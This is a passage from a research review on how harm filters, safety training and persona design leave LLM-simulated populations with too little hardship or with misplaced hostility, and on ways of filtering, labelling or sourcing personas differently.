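Instruction training can also hide hardship by making answers less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 factual questions, with ten answers to each. When answers with similar wording were grouped together, the base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and the instruction-trained model averaged 3.58. All ten of the instruction-trained model's answers fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for the base model.

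In the earlier example, 12% of adults skipped a meal. If a response model always gave the most common answer, nobody in the simulated city would have skipped one, even if the model had no bias toward happy people. The same model would overstate the rate of any hardship that most people have had. In the youth survey, 61.5% of students had been emotionally abused, under the survey's broad definition, and the model would raise that to 100%. Personas should reduce the problem by describing different people to the model, but only if they mention the relevant differences.

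### Comparing base models with safety-trained ones

If safety training is a major cause, base models should produce less cheerful populations. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that these models do. They say Li and colleagues attributed a fault of instruction-trained models to language models in general. They call this fault the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average.

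The paper's main evidence is that instruction-trained models predict human Reddit posts worse than base models of the same size. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was typically 50–100% higher. But this could reflect differences in slang, length or subject as well as mood, so it doesn't show that the trained models avoid hardship in particular.

Moon and colleagues had base models generate long life stories by answering interview questions. An instruction-trained model then removed implausible or inappropriate output. The researchers warn that this step needs care, because real people can be inconsistent for reasons such as dementia, mental illness or deception. Too strict a filter could remove some of the adversity that they used a base model to preserve.

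*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant comparison of tone. It had nine models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell their replies from human ones. The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest to detect. Toxicity was among the most useful clues for nearly all the models, and words expressing positive emotion, affection and optimism also helped distinguish models from people.

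However, base models didn't solve the emotional part of the problem. Pagan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the models that differed from people on the most topics and emotions, even though their replies were hard to detect as AI-generated. These models seem to have imitated the style of social media better than the emotions people express there.

Base models have a clearer advantage in studies of other behaviour. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. A model trained towards approved behaviour may underestimate how much people in such games reward cooperation and retaliate against bad treatment.

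The result reversed for simpler choices. The trained models won by about 4 to 1 in single-round games and about 2 to 1 in choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training helps when people behave roughly as they should according to theory. These tests concern decisions, so they can't show which kind of model reports hardship more accurately.

In *SimBench* (2025), base models were generally more accurate on questions that divided people than on those with broad agreement, while instruction-trained models showed the opposite pattern. In the youth survey, students were fairly evenly divided on persistent sadness (39.7% reported it), but most gave the same answer about being threatened or injured with a weapon at school (only 9% had been). A base model might therefore do relatively well on the sadness question and less well on the weapon question.

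Safety training also directly reduces hostile language. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) found less toxic output after instruction training in all four Llama and Gemma models it tested. Safety training is therefore a plausible cause of missing social tension, but its link to missing adversity is weaker because a person can describe an illness or a debt without hostility.

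### Simulated people who are too hostile

Some simulations err in the opposite direction. *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026) describes a small imitation of Twitter with 500 simulated Americans, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The personas came from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. In each of 5,000 steps, a simulated user saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news story or do nothing. Users who reposted something could also follow its author.

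One example persona is a married 32-year-old data analyst with a high income, who enjoys wine tasting and art galleries. She is a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden. She loves Democrats, scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump, the National Rifle Association and Christian fundamentalists.

With these full personas, almost nobody followed members of the other party, although half the posts in each feed came from an algorithm that favoured them. On the real Twitter, 20–33% of such connections cross party lines. Michailidis and Santos measured the division with the E-I index, which compares the number of links between parties, $EL$, with the number within them, $IL$:

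$$EI=\frac{EL-IL}{EL+IL}$$

A value of −1 means that all links stay within a party. If 20–33% of links cross party lines, the index is between −0.60 and −0.34.

Michailidis and Santos then removed parts of the personas and repeated each simulation ten times. Removing the lists of loves and hates and the statement of party identity significantly increased the links between parties, and removing past votes increased them further. The personas still included political leanings and views on the country's problems. Removing the same details only from users' public profiles made little difference, so the hostility came mainly from how the model played its own persona.

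They conclude that the model treated the descriptions as instructions to follow. The wording of the personas probably contributed too, because the researchers turned extreme survey ratings of groups and public figures into plain statements of love or hate. A real person who rates a politician very low may still follow a cousin who votes for him.

Safety training doesn't guarantee a harmonious population, since GPT-4o-mini has had it and still simulated one with social tension. A simulation can also have too much social tension and too little adversity at once. The data analyst, for example, hates several groups, but her persona mentions no hardship.

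Moon and colleagues found errors in both directions within one simulation. In a game in which people divided money, real Democrats gave fellow Democrats 0.66 more on average than they gave Republicans, and real Republicans favoured their own side by 0.65. With short question-and-answer personas, Qwen2.5-72B produced gaps of 1.66 for Democrats and 0.26 for Republicans. With long life stories, the gaps were 0.72 and 0.73. More detail made these simulated people more realistic but turned the Twitter users into caricatures, so the kind of detail seems to matter more than the amount.

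### How to separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effect of the harm filter from that of safety training by having a base model and its safety-trained version each play both the filtered and the unfiltered pool of the paired comparison. This invented example shows the share of simulated people who say that someone has attacked them, in a population where a survey puts the true figure at 19%:

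| Persona pool | Base model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the harm filter | 17% | 10% |
| With the harm filter | 11% | 7% |

The filter lowers the share by 6 percentage points with the base model but by only 3 with the safety-trained model, perhaps because the safety-trained model already ignores some of the attacks in the unfiltered personas. A team that used only the safety-trained model would call the filter's effect small, even though the filter removes information that another model would use.

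The two causes together lower the share by 10 points, of which the filter accounts for 6 if it is counted first and 3 if safety training is. Researchers should therefore report the results with neither cause, each cause alone, and both, instead of attributing a single percentage to the filter.

The filter could instead matter more with a safety-trained model than with a base model. A base model might infer from poor sleep and a sudden move that someone has been attacked, while a safety-trained model might report an attack only if the persona mentions it.

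Both models in the test should come from the same family and receive the same prompts in the main comparison. When Shapira and colleagues gave both models the same format, base models still won by about 5 to 1. Researchers could also follow them in reading the probability that a model assigns to each answer instead of having it write one. They should report separately how often a safety-trained model refuses questions about subjects such as sexual violence, since counting refusals as "no" would create a positivity bias.

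The pools should not go through population alignment first, because alignment selects personas based on the response model's answers and could choose different ones for each model. Researchers should also repeat the test with several model families, since one model can differ a lot from the rest, as Yi-34B does.

Persona writing needs its own control. In Hu and colleagues' pipeline, a safety-trained Llama model writes every persona, and that model might leave out hardship even when the filter is off. Researchers could have both a base model and a safety-trained model write the personas, which would double the number of combinations to eight. A simpler check would be to give the response model a person's posts instead of a persona.

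Measuring whether the filter's effect depends on the response model takes more data than measuring the effect itself. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between pools takes about 4,400 personas per pool, as calculated earlier. Detecting a 2-point difference between the filter's effects with two response models would take about twice as many, or 8,800 for each of the four combinations of pool and model, if the answers in all four were independent. Having both models play the same personas could reduce that number.

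## What a simulation loses without hardship and conflict

A shortage of victims or hostile people in a simulation makes some conclusions wrong but barely changes others. The effect depends on how differently the missing people would have answered and whether their presence would have changed how others behaved.

### Averages and small groups

Suppose a city of 100,000 adults is planning a support service for victims of violence, 6% of its adults were victims in the past year, and 30% of those victims would use the service. The service would have 1,800 users. Now suppose victims appear in the persona pool at only a third of the real rate, so 2% of the simulated adults are victims. Even if the response model simulates each victim perfectly, the simulation predicts only 600 users.

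The same simulation includes a question about library opening hours. If 70% of victims and 60% of everyone else want longer hours, real support is 60.6% and simulated support is 60.2%, a difference too small to change a council's decision.

Both errors follow from one formula. If $p$ is the real share of victims, $p'$ the simulated share, $m_v$ the average answer among victims and $m_o$ the average among everyone else, the simulated average is off by

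$$(p'-p)(m_v-m_o)$$

The error is $-0.04\times 0.10$, or −0.4 percentage points, for the library and $-0.04\times 0.30$, or −1.2 points, for the support service. An error of 1.2 points would count as excellent on most accuracy scores, but only 1.8% of adults would use the service, so the simulation has missed two-thirds of the demand. If 1% of non-victims also used it, the estimate would be 42% too low. Many kinds of adversity in the youth risk survey, such as weapon threats at school, are uncommon enough that a small error in percentage points can be a large share of the true figure.

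A small shift in an average can also lead a simulation to predict the wrong majority when opinion is nearly evenly divided. If 60% of victims and 49.6% of everyone else support a new law, real support is 50.2%, but support in the simulation is 49.8% because it includes too few victims.

Some questions concern only the victims, such as whether they would prefer a telephone line or a walk-in centre. The simulation could still give the right answer if the remaining victims are typical, but the estimate would be less precise. A pool of 1,000 personas would contain 20 victims instead of 60, which would raise the standard error of an evenly split answer from about 6.5 to 11 percentage points.

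In a simulated online forum, the missing people would have influenced others, but the formula assumes they wouldn't. If 3% of users are hostile and each discussion has 20 randomly chosen participants, 46% of discussions include at least one hostile person. If only 1% are hostile, 18% do, so the other participants meet less abuse and have less reason to answer back or leave.

### Testing content moderation

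Moderation research depends on hostile users, because without them there is nothing to moderate. *Evaluating Online Moderation via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) describes a simulator that runs each online conversation twice, once without moderation and once with it. In the moderated version, simulated users whose writing scores above 0.6 out of 1 for toxicity receive a message from a moderator or, in some runs, a ban after repeated violations. Everything else stays the same, so the difference between the two versions is the effect of moderation.

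The 30 simulated users are defined by lists of traits, not by any one person's posts. Fidone and colleagues took demographic details from the General Social Survey and combinations of Big Five scores from PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments with personality scores for some of the commenters. One user is a 30-year-old Republican man with a high income, very low agreeableness and very low emotional stability. Half of the 20 discussion topics were potentially contentious, such as immigrants and abortion.

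The response model was an uncensored version of SOLAR-10B, but its output was still too polite at first. The paper's extended version (2025) compares the toxicity of this output under three sets of instructions with that of real comments in PANDORA, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Instructions that didn't mention toxicity gave a divergence of 1.37, and almost none of the output would have triggered moderation. (The reported share is 0.03%, but this may be a misprint for 3%, since each test covered only 50 outputs per prompt.) Explicit permission to use toxic language lowered the divergence to 0.57 but made the simulated users much too hostile. The divergence fell to 0.07 when the model was instructed to decide from each user's personality and the context whether toxic language was fitting.

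The match is close, but Fidone and colleagues chose these instructions because they produced it, so it isn't independent evidence of realism. The link between personality and hostility is a better test. Agreeableness correlated with toxicity at −0.18 among real users and −0.32 among simulated ones, and conscientiousness at −0.11 and −0.16. The simulation got the directions right but made hostility depend too much on personality.

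Personalised messages in a tone chosen by the moderator reduced total toxicity by 8–11% in four of the five runs and made no difference in the fifth. The effect of a standard message ranged from a 6% reduction to a 5% increase. Banning users after their second violation reduced toxicity by 45–58% but also removed 45% of all posts and comments, many of them harmless.

Moderation mainly changed the most toxic fifth of the text. An overly positive population has little such text, so researchers would have hardly any basis for choosing between moderation strategies. Hostile users also affected each other. When Fidone and colleagues grouped the five most toxic users with the least toxic one, the group became significantly more toxic than its members had been in the full population, and this apparently included the least toxic user.

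Fidone and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not compare simulated users' reactions to moderation with those of real people. The simulated users write about as much toxic text as real Reddit users, but nobody knows whether they calm down after a warning as often as real users do, or for the same reasons.

### Simulating the spread of hateful posts

*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) based its simulated hostile users on real ones. The study followed three hateful posts on the social network Bluesky, which targeted transgender people, Muslims and diversity programmes, and one harmless post about entertainment. Each had about 2,200 to 3,900 reposts. Huang gave GPT-4o-mini each reposter's profile and up to 30 recent posts to infer the person's community, stance on the topic, account type and past engagement with hateful content. Huang describes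 no harm filter at this step, so the labels could preserve the users' hostility.

When Huang asked the safety-trained response models to play these users, they often refused. In a pilot, only 0–5% of the simulated users spread the hateful posts, compared with 92% for the harmless one. Huang then had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each user was to repost, and told it in the instructions that hostile users with a history of toxic engagement repost inflammatory content at rates of 70–95%. Some of the hostile behaviour was therefore Huang's assumption rather than the simulation's prediction.

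This table compares the simulation with the real reposts, and with simple rules that ignore what a post says:

| Measure | Real hateful posts | Average error, language model | Average error, simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposters with a hostile stance | 97.4% to 99.7% | 1.00 points | 0.66 to 0.69 points |
| Average distance between reposters in the chain of reposts | 2.16 to 2.51 | 0.73 | 1.06 to 1.07 |
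| Extra tendency to spread between users with similar histories of hateful engagement | −0.011 to +0.102 | 0.079 | 0.014 to 0.048 |

The small error in the first row is not impressive, because Huang simulated only people who had actually reposted, and nearly all of them were hostile. The language model reproduced the shape of the spread better than the simple rules did. On the last measure, its error was larger than two of the three real values, and it got the direction wrong for the post about diversity programmes.

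Huang couldn't compare the total number of reposts. Even if every user had reposted everything from the accounts they followed, the simulated hateful posts would have reached only 8–24% of the real reposters, because most of them weren't connected to each other.

The mix of users mattered, since giving them all the same generic profile changed the last measure in the table more than removing any single detail did. The effect of a warning label depended on the post. In all 15 combinations of wording and position, the label increased the spread of the anti-transgender post, by 29–48%. It barely affected the anti-Muslim post and reduced the spread of the harmless one in 8 of the 15. A population with too few hostile users might show only the reduction and make warning labels look safer than they are. Huang presents these effects as hypotheses for platforms to test.

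Simulating the response to some hateful posts requires both hostile users and realistic numbers of people who object, including some of the people targeted. Huang also examined real reposts of three posts that were more openly confrontational than the original three, which used coded language. Only 0.9–20.4% of the people who reposted them were hostile, and for one post, more than half supported the group under attack.

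### Debates that stay too calm

In *SCIOMIND*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that current language models have difficulty simulating hate speech, escalating abuse and targeted harassment. They attribute this to safety training, and add that prompts alone don't reproduce the context and emotion of real hostility. Their simulated people have personalities, changing beliefs and memories seeded from social media text, so the problem remains even with fairly elaborate personas.

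In a simulation of the reaction to the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right to abortion, 33% of responses were negative, compared with 97% of a sample of real tweets. The main emotion was fear in 19% of the simulated responses and 78% of the tweets, and joy in 24% of the simulated responses and 2.5% of the tweets.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The simulation began with equal numbers of supporters, opponents and neutral people, but the people who tweeted about the decision were probably not so evenly divided. The analysis also classified no tweets as neutral, which is implausible for a real debate and suggests that the classifier labeled neutral tweets as positive or negative. Still, these problems probably don't explain the whole gap.

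Real data and uncensored models don't fully solve the problem. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) based 100 simulated users on Twitter activity around Italy's 2022 election. They took each user's political leaning, activity level and average toxicity from the data, and included a toxicity level in the instructions for each tweet. The users debated immigration, civil rights, nuclear energy and income support for 21 simulated days. Composta and colleagues ran each of eight set-ups ten times.

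The simulated tweets varied less in tone and toxicity than the real ones, and opinions drifted towards neutral. Composta and colleagues also checked who was hostile to whom by comparing the toxicity of the most hostile replies within and between four political groups. The simulated pattern didn't correlate significantly with the real one in about 98% of runs for replies within groups and 97% for replies between them.

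The result for replies within groups is weak evidence of failure, because it rests on only four values, one per group, and with so few even a correlation of 0.9 isn't significant. The comparison between groups has 12 values, so a correlation of about 0.6 would have been significant, but very few runs reached it. Composta and colleagues suggest that longer simulations and more realistic networks might do better.

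A simulation can also have plenty of hostility but in the wrong places. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated a technology forum on Voat, a website similar to Reddit. They used an uncensored model and assigned each user one of three levels of toxicity, with 5% of users at the highest level. They compared 30 simulated months with 30 real ones. Average toxicity was too high in the simulation, but only because opening posts were much more toxic than real ones; comments were less toxic than real ones. A researcher using such a simulation to study arguments might find too many provocations at the start and too few angry replies as the arguments escalate.

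### Adding hostility by instruction

If hostile source text is missing, researchers can instruct the response model to be hostile. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, showed in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* that this can produce varied results. They gave each simulated Reddit user a background and interests invented by GPT-4o, and a separate strategy for trolling or abuse. The strategy came with a description and a few example comments, so the method still used some hostile text, but far less than building a persona pool from hostile people's posts would need.

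The simulated users replied to real Reddit discussions. Two language models judged an average of 96.8% of their comments harmful, compared with 90.4% when the instructions included no persona or strategy. With GPT-4o as the response model, adding a persona and a strategy increased the vocabulary of the trolling comments from 4,707 words to 6,902. The comments were about as varied in meaning, by one measure, as those in two existing trolling datasets. Four automatic detectors caught an average of 13.5% of the simulated comments, compared with 24–29% of those in the two datasets.

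This is good evidence that a simulation can contain varied hostility even when its source text has been filtered for harm. It doesn't show that the simulated population is realistic, because Lee and colleagues wanted difficult examples for testing detectors and so made every simulated troll write something harmful. They also note that safety-trained models may have limited the amount of openly aggressive content.

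Researchers building a social simulation have to decide how common hostile users are. In the earlier forum example, a discussion with 20 participants has an 18% chance of including at least one hostile user if 1% of users are hostile, but a 64% chance if 5% are. A researcher who chose 5% because it seemed plausible could make the forum much too hostile, and conclusions about moderation would depend on that guess. The figure has to come from data on real behaviour, but even the right figure doesn't ensure that hostility occurs in the right places, as the Voat simulation shows.

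Hostility added to a simulation can also have the wrong causes. Lee and colleagues paired backgrounds with strategies at random, so a toy collector and a military history enthusiast were equally likely to receive any given strategy. Real hostility depends on personality, past quarrels and what other people have just said. The simulated Voat users had no memory of their own and replied to the same people less often than real users did, which makes it hard for feuds to develop.

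Researchers sometimes want to choose the cause of a conflict themselves. In *Attention* (2026), a simulation about why young adults don't speak up against cyberbullying, the bully is a student who posts an embarrassing photo of a friend for fun and doesn't realise it's bullying. A fixed motive is useful because it gives the bystanders a clear situation to respond to, and the simulation doesn't need to show how common such bullies are. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) varied how threatened simulated groups felt and measured the effect on their hostility. It checked that the simulated users registered the threat, but describes direct validation against human data as infeasible. A result like this can suggest a mechanism, but it can't show how much of the conflict between real groups that mechanism explains.

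Adding bullies to a simulation doesn't make its victims realistic. People who have been harassed may react to an insult differently than people who haven't, and a pool that has lost accounts of harassment gives the response model little to base that reaction on. The design of a simulator can also hide the harm. The users in Fidone and colleagues' simulation had to post or comment at every step, so an insult could make them angrier but could never make them fall silent or leave. The simulation measured how much toxicity users produced but didn't measure how it harmed the targets.

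### Sorting uses by sensitivity

No published test compares any of these uses with and without a harm filter. The ratings in this table are therefore judgements, based on the arithmetic above and the simulations that needed hostile users:

| Use of the simulation | Probable effect of missing adversity and tension | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between flavours, colours or app layouts | Small | Victims and other people probably have similar preferences |
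| Average opinion on a subject unrelated to hardship | Small, unless opinion is evenly divided | The missing group is small |
| Testing detectors of abusive text | Small, if researchers add hostile comments | The test doesn't need realistic frequencies |
| Estimating average mood, poverty or trust in the police | Moderate to large | The answers depend directly on people's experiences |
| Planning services for victims | Large | Nearly all the demand comes from the missing group |
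| Comparing moderation strategies | Large, and possibly fatal to the comparison | Hostile users trigger the moderation and influence others |

Not all product preferences belong in the first row. Someone who has survived a burglary may value a strong door lock more than other people do, and a recovering alcoholic may want different drinks. A simulation with too few poor people would also probably overestimate demand for expensive goods. The rating is most likely to hold for choices between similar products at the same price.

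For surveys in which people answer separately, the formula gives a rough upper limit on the error from missing victims. A researcher who believes that the pool lacks at most 5% of the population, and that these people differ from everyone else by at most 20 percentage points on a question, can expect the average to be off by at most 1 point, and then has to decide whether that matters for the question. The limit doesn't apply to simulated forums, where a few missing people can change the behaviour of many others.

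## Filtering less, or filtering differently

A team could get more adversity and social tension into its persona pool by switching off the harm filter, but that would also remove whatever protection the filter gives to the people in the posts and the people who work with those posts. A good alternative would keep the hardship and most of the protection.

### The case for the harm filter

The people behind the personas never agreed to let a language model play them. The researchers who built the blog collection described it in a 2006 paper, before any model could have done so. A woman who writes about a rape on a support forum is writing for other survivors, and if she later deletes her post, the persona based on it stays in the pool. Hu and colleagues have consulted their institution's research-compliance committee and started an ethics review of the persona data, with extra procedures for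 Reddit and Twitter, but approval would not mean that the writers had consented.

Accounts of abuse also involve other people. A woman may name her former husband in a post and accuse him of a crime. If the accusation is false, a persona that includes it spreads the falsehood. If it's true, a persona that mentions her new town could help him find her.

A response model that plays hostile people well will write insults and threats. These do little damage inside a closed simulation, but researchers read samples of the output, and some of it may end up in publications or other models' training data.

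Hostile text can also put people off personas, which are profiles of typical customers. Some companies generate them from social media comments, with real quotes, for their staff to read. In *Toxic Text in Personas*, Salminen, Jung and colleagues (2021) showed 496 participants such profiles with and without toxic quotes. The toxic quotes lowered ratings of credibility and willingness to use the profile, and lowered ratings of likability, empathy and similarity to the participant even more. Women judged the toxic profiles more harshly than men did, and toxic profiles of women scored lower on those last three measures than toxic profiles of men.

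A lower credibility score is a problem for a city council that wants its staff to take simulated residents seriously, but it doesn't mean that the profile is less accurate. A team that kept only the personas its reviewers found most credible could end up with too few hostile people.

Annotators who check the pipeline's work may find the posts distressing. For one check by Hu and colleagues, four annotators each compared 210 personas with their source posts, so each annotator read at least 1,260 posts. All of these posts had passed the harm filter. If the filter had been off and one post in ten had described violence or abuse, each annotator would have read about 126 such posts.

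Realistic personas of vulnerable people can also be misused. A fraudster could test messages on thousands of simulated widows or gambling addicts and send the most effective ones to real people. He could do this with invented personas too, so the added risk depends on how much more realistic the real posts make them. Unfortunately, researchers hope to gain that same realism by filtering less.

Finally, keeping a post by mistake may expose someone permanently, a risk that deleting it avoids. Developers of general language models still delete a lot of text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered "not safe for work" content out of the model's training text and scrubbed sensitive personal details from all of it.

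These are good reasons for caution, but they don't all favour deleting the same posts. The worry about abusive output mostly concerns text written by abusers, not victims. Lack of consent is as much a problem for a gardening blog, which the filter keeps. The filter also keeps accounts of illness and bereavement, which many people would consider as private as a mugging. It therefore reduces some of these risks much more than others, and a more selective method might do better.

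### Replacing details instead of deleting posts

Hu and colleagues already treat personal details in the finished personas this way. Only about 1,100 personas (0.69%) needed invented replacements for such details. For example, "Mr. Spid" and "Baby Spid" became Tom and Lila Ridley, while the mother's nationality, approximate age and sarcastic humour stayed the same. Five annotators checked all the rewritten personas and found that every replacement had worked.

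The method takes little work because only the few personas with such details need rewriting. More personas would probably contain them if the harm filter were off, since accounts of abuse often mention other people, but the same method would still handle the names.

It doesn't protect someone whom others can recognise from her story. Suppose that a persona describes a 34-year-old nurse with two sons who has left a violent husband, and names her town, where 20,000 women live. If 1 in 50 of these women is 34, 1 in 25 is a nurse, 1 in 8 has two sons and 1 in 10 has left a violent husband, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of women who fit the description by chance is

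$$20{,}000\times\tfrac{1}{50}\times\tfrac{1}{25}\times\tfrac{1}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{10}=0.2$$

A reader who knows a woman like this can be fairly sure the persona is hers, although it contains no name. The replacement prompt in Hu and colleagues tells the model to keep cities, regions and countries, so it would leave the persona unchanged.

Someone who knew part of the nurse's story could look for her persona with a tool like the search model that Hu and colleagues use to find target groups. The source collections are public, so they could then look for her original posts.

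Vaguer details would help a lot. If the persona specified only that she was in her thirties and lived in a region with 100 times as many women, about 200 women would fit. Most surveys don't need more than an age group and a region, so the simulation would lose little. But a survivor of a famous shooting would still be identifiable, however vague the age and place, and a former husband may recognise his own marriage from very few details.

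A pipeline could treat violence in a similar way. A persona needs to include the fact that the woman's former husband was violent, but not the details of a beating. The model that writes the personas could read the unfiltered posts, and a second model could then check the finished personas for graphic details and replace them. The personas would still include the adversity, without exposing people who read only the personas to the worst details.

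A model that rewrites harmful text may also soften the facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite harmful web pages as safer training text. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The model turned the page into a conversation in which a parent gently explains racism to a child. The opening still mentions lynching, but not the date, the place or the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. A persona written in this style might say that a woman had "learned hard lessons about trust" when her husband had broken her arm.

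Tests of rewriting toxic training text have had mixed results. *Detoxification for LLM (2026)* reports that rewriting toxic text before training made models much less toxic but their writing slightly worse. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs (2026)* compared rewriting with deletion for small models whose training text was 3.39% toxic or hateful sentences. Rewriting with Llama-3.3-70B reduced the models' bias surprisingly little, possibly because it brought Llama's own style and biases into the text. Deletion reduced bias significantly but slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much, so it mattered that the deleted sentences were toxic. This supports filtering, at least for hostile text.

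Another option is to delete less of each post. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering (2026)* describes removing single tokens from training text instead of whole documents. A persona pipeline could cut the sentence about a slap from a long entry about a family Christmas and keep the rest, so fewer authors would fall below the six-post minimum. But if that sentence is the author's only mention of an assault, the filter would still remove all record of it.

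### Keeping the posts with better labels

Instead of deleting a harmful post, the pipeline could store it with a description of the harm and let each research team decide whether to use it. Here is how this might work for two of the invented posts from earlier, the account by the woman who left a violent partner and the threat to someone who had "talked":

| Stored label | Survivor's account | Threat |
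|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Violence | Threat |
| Author's role | Victim | Perpetrator |
| Graphic detail | Little | None |
| Other people | Partner and sister, unnamed | Target, unnamed |

A team planning a support service could include victims' accounts and leave out threats. A team studying moderation would want both. The filtered pool would be enough for a test of soft-drink flavours, so no one would need to be exposed to the text that filtering removed.

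The extra labels would take little extra computation, because a language model already reads every post to assign the existing two. Most of the added work would be checking them, particularly the label for the author's role, since models still sometimes confuse people who report abuse with people who commit it. If a model labels a victim as a perpetrator, a team that excludes perpetrators will still lose the victim's account.

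Storing both kinds of post would also make it easy to run the missing comparison between filtered and unfiltered pools. But it would give researchers more freedom to choose the version whose results they like. They could guard against this by choosing a version before seeing any results, or by reporting the results of both.

Salminen, Jung and Jansen (2022), in *Intentionally Biasing User Representation?*, tested a simple version of this idea. They added toxicity detection to a system that turns tens of millions of social media interactions and comments into audience profiles. Content creators could switch toxic quotes on or off. They then studied how 50 online publishing professionals reacted.

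Some of the professionals criticised the filter, others supported it, and the rest were in between. Personal taste played a part, but the filter's usefulness seemed to depend mainly on the type and topic of the story. For example, a journalist planning a series on online harassment needs quotes that would only get in the way of a piece about holiday recipes. The study identified six uses for which a toxicity filter helps, so it doesn't support removing the filter entirely. Salminen and colleagues recommend letting content creators choose whether to filter, and warn that removing toxic quotes may bias how the audience is represented.

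That finding may not apply fully to social simulation. A publisher who switches the quotes off knows they are missing and can switch them back on. Someone reading the results of a simulation usually can't switch them back on, so researchers would need to publish the setting with the results. The switch also covers toxic quotes but not calm accounts of hardship.

Labeling posts doesn't solve the problem of consent, and the team would have to store the most sensitive posts instead of deleting them. The team could limit the risk by keeping the posts on a restricted server and sharing only personas with vague details. It could also use language models for most of the checking and show human annotators only small samples, with warnings and the right to refuse.

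### Asking people for their stories

Researchers could avoid the consent problem by asking people to describe their hardships for this purpose. Park and colleagues produced accurate simulations of individuals from two-hour interviews about their lives. However, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues point out that such interviews are expensive and that sharing the stories of living people raises privacy problems (*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, 2024).

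The time needed depends on how researchers recruit. Suppose they want to interview 200 victims of a crime that affects 6% of adults. With random recruitment, they would need to interview about 3,333 people, which would take about 6,667 hours at two hours each. If they gave those 3,333 people a five-minute questionnaire and then interviewed only the 200 victims, they would need about 678 hours. They could add the 200 stories to a larger pool and weight them so that victims made up 6% of it. Reweighting can work here because the pool would include enough real victims, but it can't restore experiences that the harm filter has removed.

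Victims who are still in danger, or who find the subject too painful, would be more likely to refuse an interview, so the stories might include too many recoveries. The interviews could also upset those who agreed. A participant can consent to the use of her own story but not on behalf of the husband or brother who appears in it, so researchers would still have to change names and blur details. Few people would volunteer to describe how they harass strangers online, so interviews are a better source of stories about adversity than about social tension.

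### Life stories from base models

Moon and colleagues had base models write the life stories instead. Their method, Anthology, produced about 10,000 backstories. It uses a simple prompt, "Tell me about yourself", because academic wording would lead the model to invent more highly educated people. In the example they print, a person in their sixties recalls going to school hungry. Their mother spent their allowance on red roses at 29 cents a stem, and they would have preferred bread and milk but didn't dare to object.

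The project did not need bloggers to supply these detailed accounts of adversity. Moon and colleagues say that instruction-trained models are completely unsuitable for writing such stories because their answers are short and evasive.

A backstory may not state the narrator's age or income, so the researchers ask the model demographic questions several times and estimate the probability of each answer. They then match the backstories to real survey participants. The weight of a match between person $i$ and backstory $j$ is

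$$w_{ij}=\prod_{l=1}^{k}P(d_{jl}=t_{il})$$

where $t_{il}$ is the person's answer to demographic question $l$ and $d_{jl}$ is the backstory's. If the narrator has a 90% probability of being a woman and a 50% probability of being in her thirties, the match with a real woman in her thirties has a weight of $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$.

They tested the method on six to eight questions from each of three surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The surveys covered biomedical and food issues, political types, and AI and human enhancement. Compared with simpler ways of describing people to a model, the backstories improved the match with real answers by up to 18% and measures of consistency by up to 27%.

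These are useful gains, but the surveys weren't mainly about hardship. The matching also uses only demographic traits, so if the model writes too few stories in which women in their thirties experience violence, the matched population will have too few victims, however well its ages and incomes fit.

For social tension there is better evidence. In their 2026 study of identity and cooperation, Moon and colleagues used longer life stories, based on interview questions from the American Voices Project. The money-dividing game described earlier was one of four experiments they simulated on how much more people give or entrust to members of their own party than to members of the other one. With separate results for Democrats and Republicans, this makes eight comparisons. The real gaps ranged from 0.65 to 2.46. The published figures imply these average errors:

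| Response model | Short question-and-answer personas | Long life stories |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The life stories reduced the error by nearly half with Mistral-Small and by more than 70% with the other two models, without any hostile posts as source text. But favouring one's own party in a game is a mild form of conflict, so the result doesn't show that the same simulated people would send realistic threats, or that the right number of them would have suffered abuse.

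Backstories carry little privacy risk unless the model repeats a real person's story from its training text. But they don't establish how common each hardship should be. Researchers could use surveys to set those frequencies, as they could with real personas, but the model would then supply only the details.

### Training models on harmful text

So far the remedies have concerned personas. When researchers train the response model itself on human posts, as Lei and colleagues did, they also have to decide whether to include harmful posts. Most of the evidence on this question comes from general-purpose models.

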